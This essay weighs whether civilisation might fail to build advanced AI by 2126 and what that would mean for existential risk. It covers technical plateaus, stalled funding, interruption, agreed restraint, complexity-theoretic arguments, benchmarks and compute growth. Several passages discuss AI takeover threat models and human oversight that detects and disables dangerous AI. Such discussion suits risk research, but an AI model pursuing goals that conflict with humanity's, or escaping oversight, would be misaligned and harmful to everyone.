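# Could civilisation fail to develop advanced AI within a century, and what would that mean for long-run catastrophic risk?

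## What it would mean to fail at building advanced AI

Advanced AI is AI that does nearly all the cognitive work of human experts, including research, at least as well as they do. Most writing about humanity's long-term future assumes that somebody will build it this century. The possibility that nobody will have built it by about 2126 gets much less attention. This could happen because the problem is too hard, the effort runs out of resources, a disaster ends it, or societies agree not to build such a system.

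The assumption matters a good deal to estimates of global catastrophic risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total risk to humanity's future this century at 10 to 20 per cent. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) warned that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement, and he attributed most of the danger to technologies that do not exist yet, including machine intelligence. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch about his book *The Precipice*, also expected the next hundred years to bring risks from engineered pandemics and AI whose goals conflict with human ones.

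Taking advanced AI out of such an estimate is not a matter of subtracting its share. The danger from AI largely drops out, but so does any help that AI would have given against the other dangers. Write *A* for the event that somebody builds advanced AI by 2126, and *C* for a catastrophe that ends or ruins humanity's future. Then

P(*C*) = P(*A*) × P(*C* given *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*C* given not *A*).

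Debate about AI risk mostly concerns P(*C* given *A*). The subject here is the two quantities in the last product, the second of which is an average over quite different worlds. A world that gave up AI by treaty and a world that lost its chip factories in a nuclear war would both lack advanced AI in 2126, but might have little else in common.

### Where the threshold lies

Whether civilisation has failed to develop advanced AI depends on how "advanced AI" is defined. In late 2026 some people already apply the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely meaning AI of roughly human breadth) to existing systems. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).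 Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that much of the industry uses, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to the same report.

Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that human-level machine intelligence was already here by any reasonable criteria. According to *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (Duraisamy 2026), they define general intelligence as breadth and depth, without requiring perfection or universality. Even if they are right, it could still be true that no existing system does nearly all expert work. Johnson, an expert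 quoted on Astra in the Australian magazine Information Age, thinks the public evidence cannot settle the matter because no definition is stable enough to measure against. Walsh, also quoted there, doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist.

A 2016 survey, which Ord described to Fitch, set a demanding test. Researchers asked more than three hundred machine-learning specialists when AI would accomplish *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the average answer gave a 50 per cent chance by 2061. AI could transform the world and still fail this test for decades if humans remained better or cheaper at a single manual trade. By the definition in the *Nature* article, the attempt to build advanced AI has already succeeded. Forrester complains, with some justice, that critics keep raising the bar for AGI towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best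 humans in practically every field.

A sensible threshold between those extremes is AI that can do nearly all expert cognitive work. This excludes manual labour and allows for a few gaps, but it includes research, including research on AI itself, which is the ability that matters most for what happens next. The systems of late 2026 do not meet this threshold.

Another way to draw the line is by danger. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) call AI "extremely powerful" once it has the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. A system that helped a terrorist group make a lethal virus, but could not run a laboratory or argue a case in court, would meet this definition while lacking the expertise to count as advanced AI.

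AI could still cause harm in a century without advanced AI. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues, in response to Cappelen and colleagues, that harm can build up as many ordinary AI systems spread through banks, armies and governments and leave those institutions fragile, much as banks grew fragile before past financial crises. A halt in technical progress, she argues, does not remove that danger. In a December 2025 reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues answered that weak AI which drove humanity extinct over some hundreds of years would count as powerful on their definition, because they consider such a long period. This answer keeps their definition intact, but it means that they and Vredenburgh could disagree about whether the same stagnant technology had reached a plateau. Defining the threshold by AI's ability to do expert work avoids this problem, but harm from lesser AI must then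 be counted separately.

### Four routes to a century without advanced AI

Cappelen and colleagues begin from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they call the ways this could happen survival stories. In two of them, powerful AI exists but humanity survives, either because the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy it (alignment) or because people can detect and disable the dangerous systems (oversight). In the other two, powerful AI never comes, either because scientific barriers stop it (a *technical plateau*) or because humanity bans the research (a *cultural plateau*).

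The two plateaus can overlap, since humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway and never find out. This doesn't affect how Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of survival, because they ask only how likely each safeguard is to work if the earlier ones fail. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the line between the plateaus is blurry. Scientific progress depends on investment, talent and suitable norms as well as on facts about algorithms, so they let readers decide how to classify a case where AI research struggled because of a lack of funding or researchers' attitudes.

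That grouping is good enough for a question about survival, but less satisfactory for a question about the following century, because a field that has run out of money can start again when money returns, unlike one that has reached a scientific barrier. Research that dries up therefore needs its own category, *stalled effort*. *Interruption*, in which some larger disaster stops the work, also needs one. Cappelen and colleagues touch on interruption in their reply, noting that the United States and China might fall into nuclear conflict over the AI race before either had built powerful AI, but they set the case aside because they were classifying ways to survive AI. They also say that they do not regard their scheme as uniquely correct and expect others to supplement it.

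| Route | What stops the work | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science or engineering is too hard, and AI stops improving short of advanced AI | Every known method levels off and nobody finds a better one |
| Stalled effort | Money, chips, power or researchers no longer suffice, though nothing forbids the work | Investors pull out after years of losses and no government replaces them |
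| Interruption | War, pandemic, depression or collapse breaks off the work for decades or longer | A war destroys the few factories that can make the most advanced chips |
| Agreed restraint | Societies could build advanced AI but jointly decide not to, and enforce the decision | A treaty caps the computing power of any one project, and inspectors check |

Agreed restraint is close to what Cappelen and his co-authors call a cultural plateau, except that the ban in their scenario has to hold for thousands of years.

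Some cases are still hard to classify. Suppose each further gain in ability costs ten times as much as the one before. If a large country could pay for the next step but prefers to spend the money on something else, the effort has stalled. If the next step would cost more than the world economy could ever supply, "lack of funds" is a misleading description, and the case belongs under technical plateau. A crash that ruins AI companies and little else counts as a stalled effort, whereas a depression deep enough to ruin universities and chip makers too counts as an interruption. A ban in one country is not agreed restraint while other countries carry on, although it may help to stall the effort by depriving it of people and money.

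The phrase "failure through coordination" can mean two nearly opposite things. It can mean a stalled effort, in which societies are too disorganised to build advanced AI because they quarrel over chips, let power grids decay and cannot keep a large project going. It can also mean agreed restraint, in which countries able to build the technology coordinate well enough to hold one another to a promise not to. The institutions that could do this might also be useful against other dangers, and a world too disorganised to build AI would lack them.

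### Three kinds of danger

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom defines existential risk in similar terms. Ord gave Fitch two examples in which people survive: a ruined environment that reduces humanity to foraging forever, and a worldwide totalitarian regime from which nobody can escape. A nuclear war that killed billions would be a global catastrophe, but because the loss must be permanent, it would be existential only if the survivors never recovered. An interruption of AI research could likewise be either kind of catastrophe, depending on whether humanity recovered.

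*Background risk* is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. In a house with bad wiring, for example, the chance of a fire is tiny on any one night but much larger over forty years. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, the risk over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*. A hypothetical yearly risk of one in a thousand comes to about 9.5 per cent over a century.

*Transition risk* is the one-off danger of passing from one condition to another. For a family rewiring an old house, it is the danger on the day the electrician opens the walls. Living in the house for longer does not by itself make that day more dangerous, and waiting for a better electrician may make it safer, but the family has to live with the old wiring in the meantime. The wiki entry *State vs. step risk* (2024), which calls background risk "state risk" and transition risk "step risk", traces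 the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Its standard example of a background risk is an asteroid strike, and its perhaps clearest example of a transition risk is AI. The entry associates background risk with nature and transition risk with human activity, but this is only a tendency, since nuclear arsenals are made by humans and the danger from them accumulates year after year.

Failing to develop advanced AI would avoid the risks of the transition but leave civilisation exposed to other catastrophic risks for longer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The comparison depends on the claim that the condition is fatal, and much of what we still need to find out is how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence.

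According to the influential *time of perils* hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Ord pictures humanity on a narrow ledge with a drop on one side, and he told Fitch he believes this is the most dangerous period people will ever face. If he is right, a century without advanced AI could prolong the danger, unless something else ends it.

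### Delay, a century's absence, and never

A *delay* means advanced AI comes later than most people expected but still before 2126, in 2070 for instance. A *century's absence* means nobody has built it by 2126, though somebody still might later. *Permanent absence* means nobody ever does. Writers easily confuse the three, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Cappelen and colleagues, for example, work with a span of a few thousand years. They note some researchers' doubts about current methods, such as whether larger language models will ever learn to plan and whether enough human text exists to train them, and reply that these doubts may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. That reply seems fair over millennia but is much weaker over one century, because a few lost decades are a large part of a hundred years. A ban would also be more likely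 to last until 2126 than for thousands of years. They say their challenges could also apply to shorter periods, but the challenges would have to be reassessed.

The moral stakes also depend on the kind of failure. Bostrom counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. He supposes that a mature civilisation could build superintelligent minds, so permanently renouncing advanced AI might well qualify. If advanced AI is impossible in principle, however, its absence would not count, because it was never part of the feasible maximum. Delay matters far less to Bostrom, who calls even several million years "brief" given how long the future could be. On his reckoning, a century without advanced AI is not a catastrophe in itself, and what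 matters is whether something irreversible happens during it.

Almost the reverse is true for people alive in 2026. Nearly all of them will be dead by 2126, so a century without advanced AI would be the same for them as never having it, whether it might have helped or harmed them. Bostrom takes this standpoint in his 2026 paper and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

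Advanced AI may also arrive suddenly after a long delay. An *overhang* is a build-up of unused computing power and knowledge that allows a sudden jump in capability once a limit is lifted. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists a hardware overhang among the factors that could increase the risk from AI. A treaty that stopped the training of larger models but let chip factories keep running would add to the overhang every year, and a government that broke the treaty in its fortieth year could develop AI much faster than anyone could have at the start. A war that destroyed the factories would not leave such a stockpile of chips.

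## Failure because the problem is too hard

People who expect AI to reach a technical plateau may hold one of three views. Some think advanced AI is impossible, no matter how much time or money people spend on it. Others think it is possible in principle but would take more computation than anyone will ever have. The most modest view is that engineers could build it, but not with the methods that AI companies use in 2026. This last view is the most plausible, but it gives the least reason to expect that nobody will have advanced AI by 2126, because somebody may find better methods before then.

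Sceptics often argue informally, which makes it hard to tell which of these views they hold. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, used theoretical computer science to restate several well-known arguments about language models, the networks trained largely on text that underlie most chatbots. Some amount to the claim that no program could produce human-level language, or that any such program would take too long to run. Others amount to the claim that no feasible amount of data would be enough to learn it, that these networks cannot represent what they would need to, or that human language is not a computation at all. Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many are claims about learning, even when they sound like claims of impossibility.

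### Whether advanced AI is impossible

Cappelen and colleagues summarise an argument, discussed by the philosopher David Chalmers, that intelligence may not be a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Intelligence involves learning, reasoning, language, creativity and much else, and improving each ability separately might produce a machine that beats humans at many tasks without being more intelligent overall. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, similarly complains that predictions of AI doom rest on intuitions about a word with no technical definition.

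Cappelen and colleagues report Bostrom's reply that speed, at least, is a quantity. A machine that had the same thoughts as a human, but a trillion times faster, would be superintelligent in a clear enough sense. The argument he is answering is in any case about superintelligence, and it mostly does not apply to advanced AI, which is defined by the work it can do. A machine could draft contracts as well as a lawyer and design drug trials as well as an epidemiologist whether or not those skills lie on a common scale. Danger does not depend on such a scale either. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of AI systems, each only about as capable as a human, controlling weapons and large parts of the economy.

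Other arguments hold that human minds do something no computer can. The best known comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, and Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still places it among the serious challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer. Their argument rests on a 1931 theorem by Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, a true statement *G* that the rules cannot prove. If a mathematician's reasoning consists of running some program, that program amounts to a set of rules, so there is a *G* that it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose claim that the mathematician can still see that *G* is true, and conclude that the mathematician was not running that program.

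The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that *G* is true. *G* is true only if the rules are consistent, and nobody has a list of the rules by which their own mind works, let alone a proof that those rules never produce a contradiction. Even if the argument were sound, it would not rule out much. An AI system that could prove every theorem in the mathematical literature, and several thousand new ones, would be an expert mathematician even if it could not prove its own *G*.

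Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach the same conclusion without relying on Gödel in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture well enough. Since a computer can only run mathematical models, they conclude, no computer will ever have such intelligence. This would be a serious obstacle to copying a particular brain, but it is less clear why it should matter for doing the same work by other means, as chess programs do when they beat world champions without modelling the human nervous system.

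The general reply to all such arguments is that the brain is a physical system that already does expert work, so it is too strong to call building another such system impossible. But this doesn't quite prove that a digital computer could do the work. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thinking may be some kind of computation, but not one that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could carry out. If Penrose were right, engineers would have to find the physical process responsible and build hardware that uses it, which might well take longer than a century. However, nobody has shown that the brain relies on such a process, and without that evidence the claim that advanced AI is impossible deserves little weight.

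### Whether it is computationally out of reach

A task that is possible in principle can still take too many steps to finish in practice. Suppose a search takes 2^*n* steps, where *n* is the size of the problem. That is about a thousand steps at *n* = 10 and about 10^30 at *n* = 100, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps a second roughly 40,000 years. Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* if no method can keep the number of steps below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*^3.

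In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious attempt to show that human-like AI is out of reach in this sense. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what humans do in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thinking is a kind of computation, so a program of the kind she wants certainly exists, and her problem is to find it.

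In the formal version, a situation *s* is a string of up to *n* binary digits, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. In each situation, some smaller set of behaviours *B*ₛ would be human-like. Ingenia draws samples from a distribution *D* of situations paired with behaviours, and must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

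The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of pure guessing. The small margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations grow more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. If ten behaviours out of a thousand would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. She can also fail on most attempts, as long as her chance of success does not become negligible.

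To show that no fast method can do even this, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a more artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some efficient program of limited size predicts every label correctly or no program of that size predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

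Suppose Ingenia did have a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. They would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a good predictor must exist, so the first case holds. If it doesn't, the second case almost certainly holds. Every step is fast, so this would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which has none. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method cannot exist.

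They conclude from this that any AI system built in "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They also argue that building the mind in pieces wouldn't help, since a fast way of making and joining the pieces would be a fast way of making the whole. They are mainly arguing against the claim that AGI is inevitable. But if the theorem showed what they say it does, it would also be the best available evidence for a technical plateau, because it covers future learning methods as well as present ones.

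The proof by van Rooij and colleagues doesn't appear to show that building AGI with machine learning is impossible. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* stands for two different things. In the informal description it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no fast method can learn every such distribution. Computer scientists have known for decades that some easily computed functions are hard to learn. For instance, the "behaviours" could be generated with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data in a way that nobody can practically reverse. Nothing in the proof connects human behaviour with distributions like that.

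Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things computers can already do. The mathematics does not depend on the samples being about humans, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and conclude that no computer can learn to classify them, although computers learned to do so more than a decade ago. The same proof would show that a computer cannot learn to separate dark images from bright ones, which takes little more than averaging their brightness.

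The underlying mistake is to infer the difficulty of a particular case from the difficulty of the worst case. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. This problem is intractable in general if, as nearly everyone assumes, P ≠ NP (roughly, some problems whose answers are quick to check are not quick to solve). Yet many individual formulas are easy because of their structure. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities at every scale. A learning method with the right built-in assumptions can exploit such structure, as networks designed for images do, even though no method does well on every conceivable problem.

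One might try to repair the proof by arguing that humans can carry out any algorithm, including ones that generate unlearnable patterns, so human behaviour must contain some unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working memory and need pen and paper to carry out long procedures. The learning problem may become much easier if the data include what they write down, and may be hard only for a trivial reason if the data leave it out. For example, nobody could predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but no one would call that a limit on AI. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, only that nobody has proved it isn't.

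There are two further reasons to doubt that the theorem has much bearing on advanced AI. First, the formal problem sets such a low standard of success that existing systems seem to meet it, at least in everyday situations. A chatbot's answer to an ordinary question is human-like far more often than a random string of letters would be. Van Rooij and colleagues would reply that the likeness breaks down under rigorous testing and as situations become more complex. That may be true, but the formal problem only requires beating chance by a small margin. Second, advanced AI need not be human-like. A system that found correct proofs by methods no mathematician would think of could do a mathematician's job even if it failed every test of human-likeness.

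Guerzhoy makes a more general argument against intractability, based on human origins. If producing minds capable of human-level language is intractable, he reasons, then either the Earth solved an intractable problem, which would mean that P = NP, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks it would be better to doubt P ≠ NP, an unusual position that some experts hold, than to accept the unlikely event. This is a good reason to doubt the broad claim that creating minds is computationally hopeless. It doesn't refute the theorem, because evolution never had to match a given distribution of behaviour from samples. It is also little help in estimating how soon people could repeat what took evolution billions of years on a whole planet.

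Some problems really are too hard to solve, but worst-case hardness has been a poor guide to what computers can do in practice. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, says that AI and other advances have delivered most of the benefits that would follow if P equalled NP, while encryption remains unbroken.

### Whether present methods can get there

In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In a 2022 paper, LeCun argued that human-level ability requires a *world model*, an internal representation of how the world works and how it would respond to different actions. On this view, text contains too little information for a system to learn such a model. Guerzhoy classes this as a claim about learning, since a large enough network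 could in principle represent a world model.

Gary Marcus has objected that language models cannot reason reliably with symbols, as people do in algebra or logic. In 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. When he challenged Jensen Huang's announcement of AGI in September 2026, he was making a much safer claim than that title, because a system can fall short of AGI while improving quickly. If deep learning is hitting a wall, test results should have started to level off.

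ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5 per cent. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, and on 3 September the Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent. These results count against the view that such systems only repeat patterns from their training data, because the puzzles were designed to be new.

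On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what information stays available to it. OpenAI had designed some features of that harness, and the ARC Prize Foundation considers the lower score the fair one to compare with other models' scores. The foundation also said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The size of the difference suggests that some apparent limits of the model may be limits of the harness.

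Mathematics is a harder test of Marcus's objection. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems collected by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them when the tier was launched in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch had corrected errors affecting 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems in June, but the corrections cannot plausibly explain most of the rise. Solving these problems seems to require something that deserves to be called symbolic reasoning, however the system works inside.

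Several older predictions of limits have proved wrong. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the language model GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals", which it failed to complete correctly, and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Guerzhoy recounts that GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, proved them wrong within the year. He allows that they may have been right about the need for a world model and wrong only in thinking that one couldn't be learned from text. GPT-3's success at arithmetic doesn't refute their separate claim that a system trained on text alone does not understand meaning. But that claim gives little reason to expect a plateau in AI progress if such a system can do the work without understanding.

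METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time nearer to four months, but none of these figures suggests a plateau.

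METR's measurements have reached a ceiling, however. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable because its collection contains too few tasks that long. If progress on long tasks had stopped in the summer of 2026, METR's chart could not have shown it. ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4, the tests that did show rapid progress that summer, have little or no room left for higher scores. A 50 per cent horizon is also the task length at which a system fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept.

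The better evidence for a remaining limit comes from work that nobody can grade automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, but they test research, which is the ability that matters most here.

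The companies' own figures also show a gap. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Yet more than half of the agents' *successful* tasks of four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. If they are even roughly right, humans still led most of the work, but Claude's share was growing fast.

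One explanation for this pattern is that companies can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proofs and programs. No such check exists for choosing a worthwhile question or noticing that a result is uninteresting. If that explanation is right, present methods might level off at models that are far better than most experts at solving problems but worse at deciding which problems to solve. That would still be a technical plateau, and a more credible one than those Marcus or Bender and Koller described, but the evidence for it consists of a few months of observations of systems that were still improving.

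LeCun's prediction is also hard to test because the systems of 2026 are no longer simply predictors of text. Companies also train them by trial and error and surround them with tools and software for managing memory. If someone builds advanced AI in 2040 by adding a learned world model to a descendant of Astra, LeCun could fairly say that language models were not enough, and OpenAI could fairly say that it had been on the right path. Either way, civilisation would have developed advanced AI within the century.

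### From a dead end to a century of failure

Suppose that language models do turn out to be a dead end. Advanced AI would then arrive later, but a century without it would require every other approach to fail as well. Write *L* for the event that language models and their close descendants never lead to advanced AI, and *O* for the event that nothing else does by 2126. Then

P(technical plateau lasting until 2126) = P(*L*) × P(*O* given *L*).

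As an illustration, someone might be 80 per cent sure that language models will fail (*L*) and think that, if they do, there is a 15 per cent chance that everything else will fail too. That person would put the probability of a century-long plateau at only 12 per cent. Confidence that language models will fail is therefore a poor guide to whether the whole attempt will fail.

The best-known sceptics about language models generally leave open the possibility that other approaches could work. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an architecture built around world models, and Marcus suggests combining neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. If either is right about what is missing, researchers have a good idea of where to look and a century in which to do it. Computer science itself is less than a century old, counting from 1936, when Alan Turing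 published his mathematical model of a computer.

Another route is brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to reconstruct how its cells work together, then simulate it on a computer. This is a very long way off. In 2024 an international team called FlyWire published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has roughly 86 billion. For researchers to map a whole human brain by 2126, the number of neurons they can map would have to double about every five years. That rate isn't absurd, but a wiring diagram alone probably wouldn't be enough to run a simulation.

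Emulation avoids some of the obstacles to machine learning. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about finding a program from samples of behaviour, so it does not apply to copying the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Emulation also does not require anyone to understand intelligence. But if Penrose is right about the physics of the brain, a digital emulation would fail for the same reason as any other program.

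The routes are therefore not independent. If language models failed despite so much money and talent, it would be reasonable to suspect that the problem is harder than it looked and raise the estimate of P(*O* given *L*). Several decades of failed alternatives would raise it further, but nobody has evidence of that kind in 2026. Funders might also give up after language models failed, leaving most of the other routes untried. That would count as a stalled effort, even if people at the time blamed the science.

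## Failure because the effort cannot be sustained

The attempt to build advanced AI could also fail because its funders run short of money, chips, electricity or researchers before the science is finished. Spending on AI cannot keep growing this fast for long, but growth could slow without stopping, and even slow growth adds up over a century.

### How fast the effort is growing

*Effective compute* combines physical computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If *T* is the amount of computation that goes into training a model and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, then

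effective compute = *A* × *T*.

A company that learns to train an equally good model with a third of the computation has tripled *A*. Its existing chips can now do what would have taken three times as many before.

The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In Epoch AI's recorded discussion *AI in 2040*, one speaker suspected that growth had already fallen below that rate and expected it to slow within about two years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives more cautious figures, in which better hardware multiplies effective compute by about 1.5 each year, larger investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. Together these multiply it by about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10.

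The figure for algorithms is much the least certain, because nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, inferred it from the equation

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* the computation that went into training it, *k* the capability gained from more computation, and *b* the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. Small errors in *k* change this answer a great deal. One family of Meta's models gave a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the whole plausible range ran from 1 to 50.

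Other estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that matching an existing capability becomes 16 to 60 times cheaper each year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a factor of only 1.6 when data and model size are fixed. At the frontier, physical computing power seems to have mattered most. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a nearly 5,000-fold gain there to more compute and only a 7.5-fold gain to algorithmic improvements shared by all developers.

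The two factors may also depend on each other. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that better algorithms help large models far more than small ones. Compared with an older type of network, modern methods made very small models about 8 times as efficient, and models at the scale of 2023's large ones an estimated 3,360 times as efficient. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this dependence with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. If *T* stops growing, capability can never exceed *T*², however good the algorithms become. The real dependence is probably milder, but a shortage of chips could slow progress in algorithms too.

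### Why the current pace must end

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres for AI. That was 77 per cent more than the year before. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach $11.6 trillion a year in about five years, nearly a tenth of current world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. The world invests only about a quarter of its output in everything, including houses, roads and power stations.

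AI might make the world economy larger, but if spending were still doubling every year, an economy 50% larger would postpone the limit by only about seven months.

Physical shortages may slow growth sooner. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory these chips need, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. New factories take years to build. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor generates, and new power lines can take longer to build than the data centre. People also object to living near these projects, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026.

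None of these shortages explains a failure lasting a century, since factories and power stations can be built within decades. Forecasts of an imminent limit have also been wrong before. In 2023, The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quoted a warning that another tenfold increase in computing power would be "not practical" because it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Three years later, companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A limit on the share of world output that can be spent on computing power is much harder to overcome. It implies that growth in this spending, the largest source of growth in computing power, will slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy within a decade.

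### What slow growth would still achieve

Suppose the boom ends by 2036, leaving 90 years until 2126. The table shows how much effective compute would grow in that time at various steady rates, and how long the same growth would take at the recent pace of about tenfold a year.

| Growth per year | Total growth over 90 years | Time needed at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none |
| 1% | 2.4-fold | 5 months |
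| 5% | 80-fold | 2 years |
| 10% | 5,300-fold | 4 years |
| 20% | 13-million-fold | 7 years |

A century of slow growth would thus achieve only as much as a few more years of the boom, but those few years could matter a lot. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released about four years earlier. GPT-2 could barely keep a paragraph coherent. Growth of 20 per cent a year would comfortably exceed that increase by 2126, whereas 10 per cent would fall well short of it.

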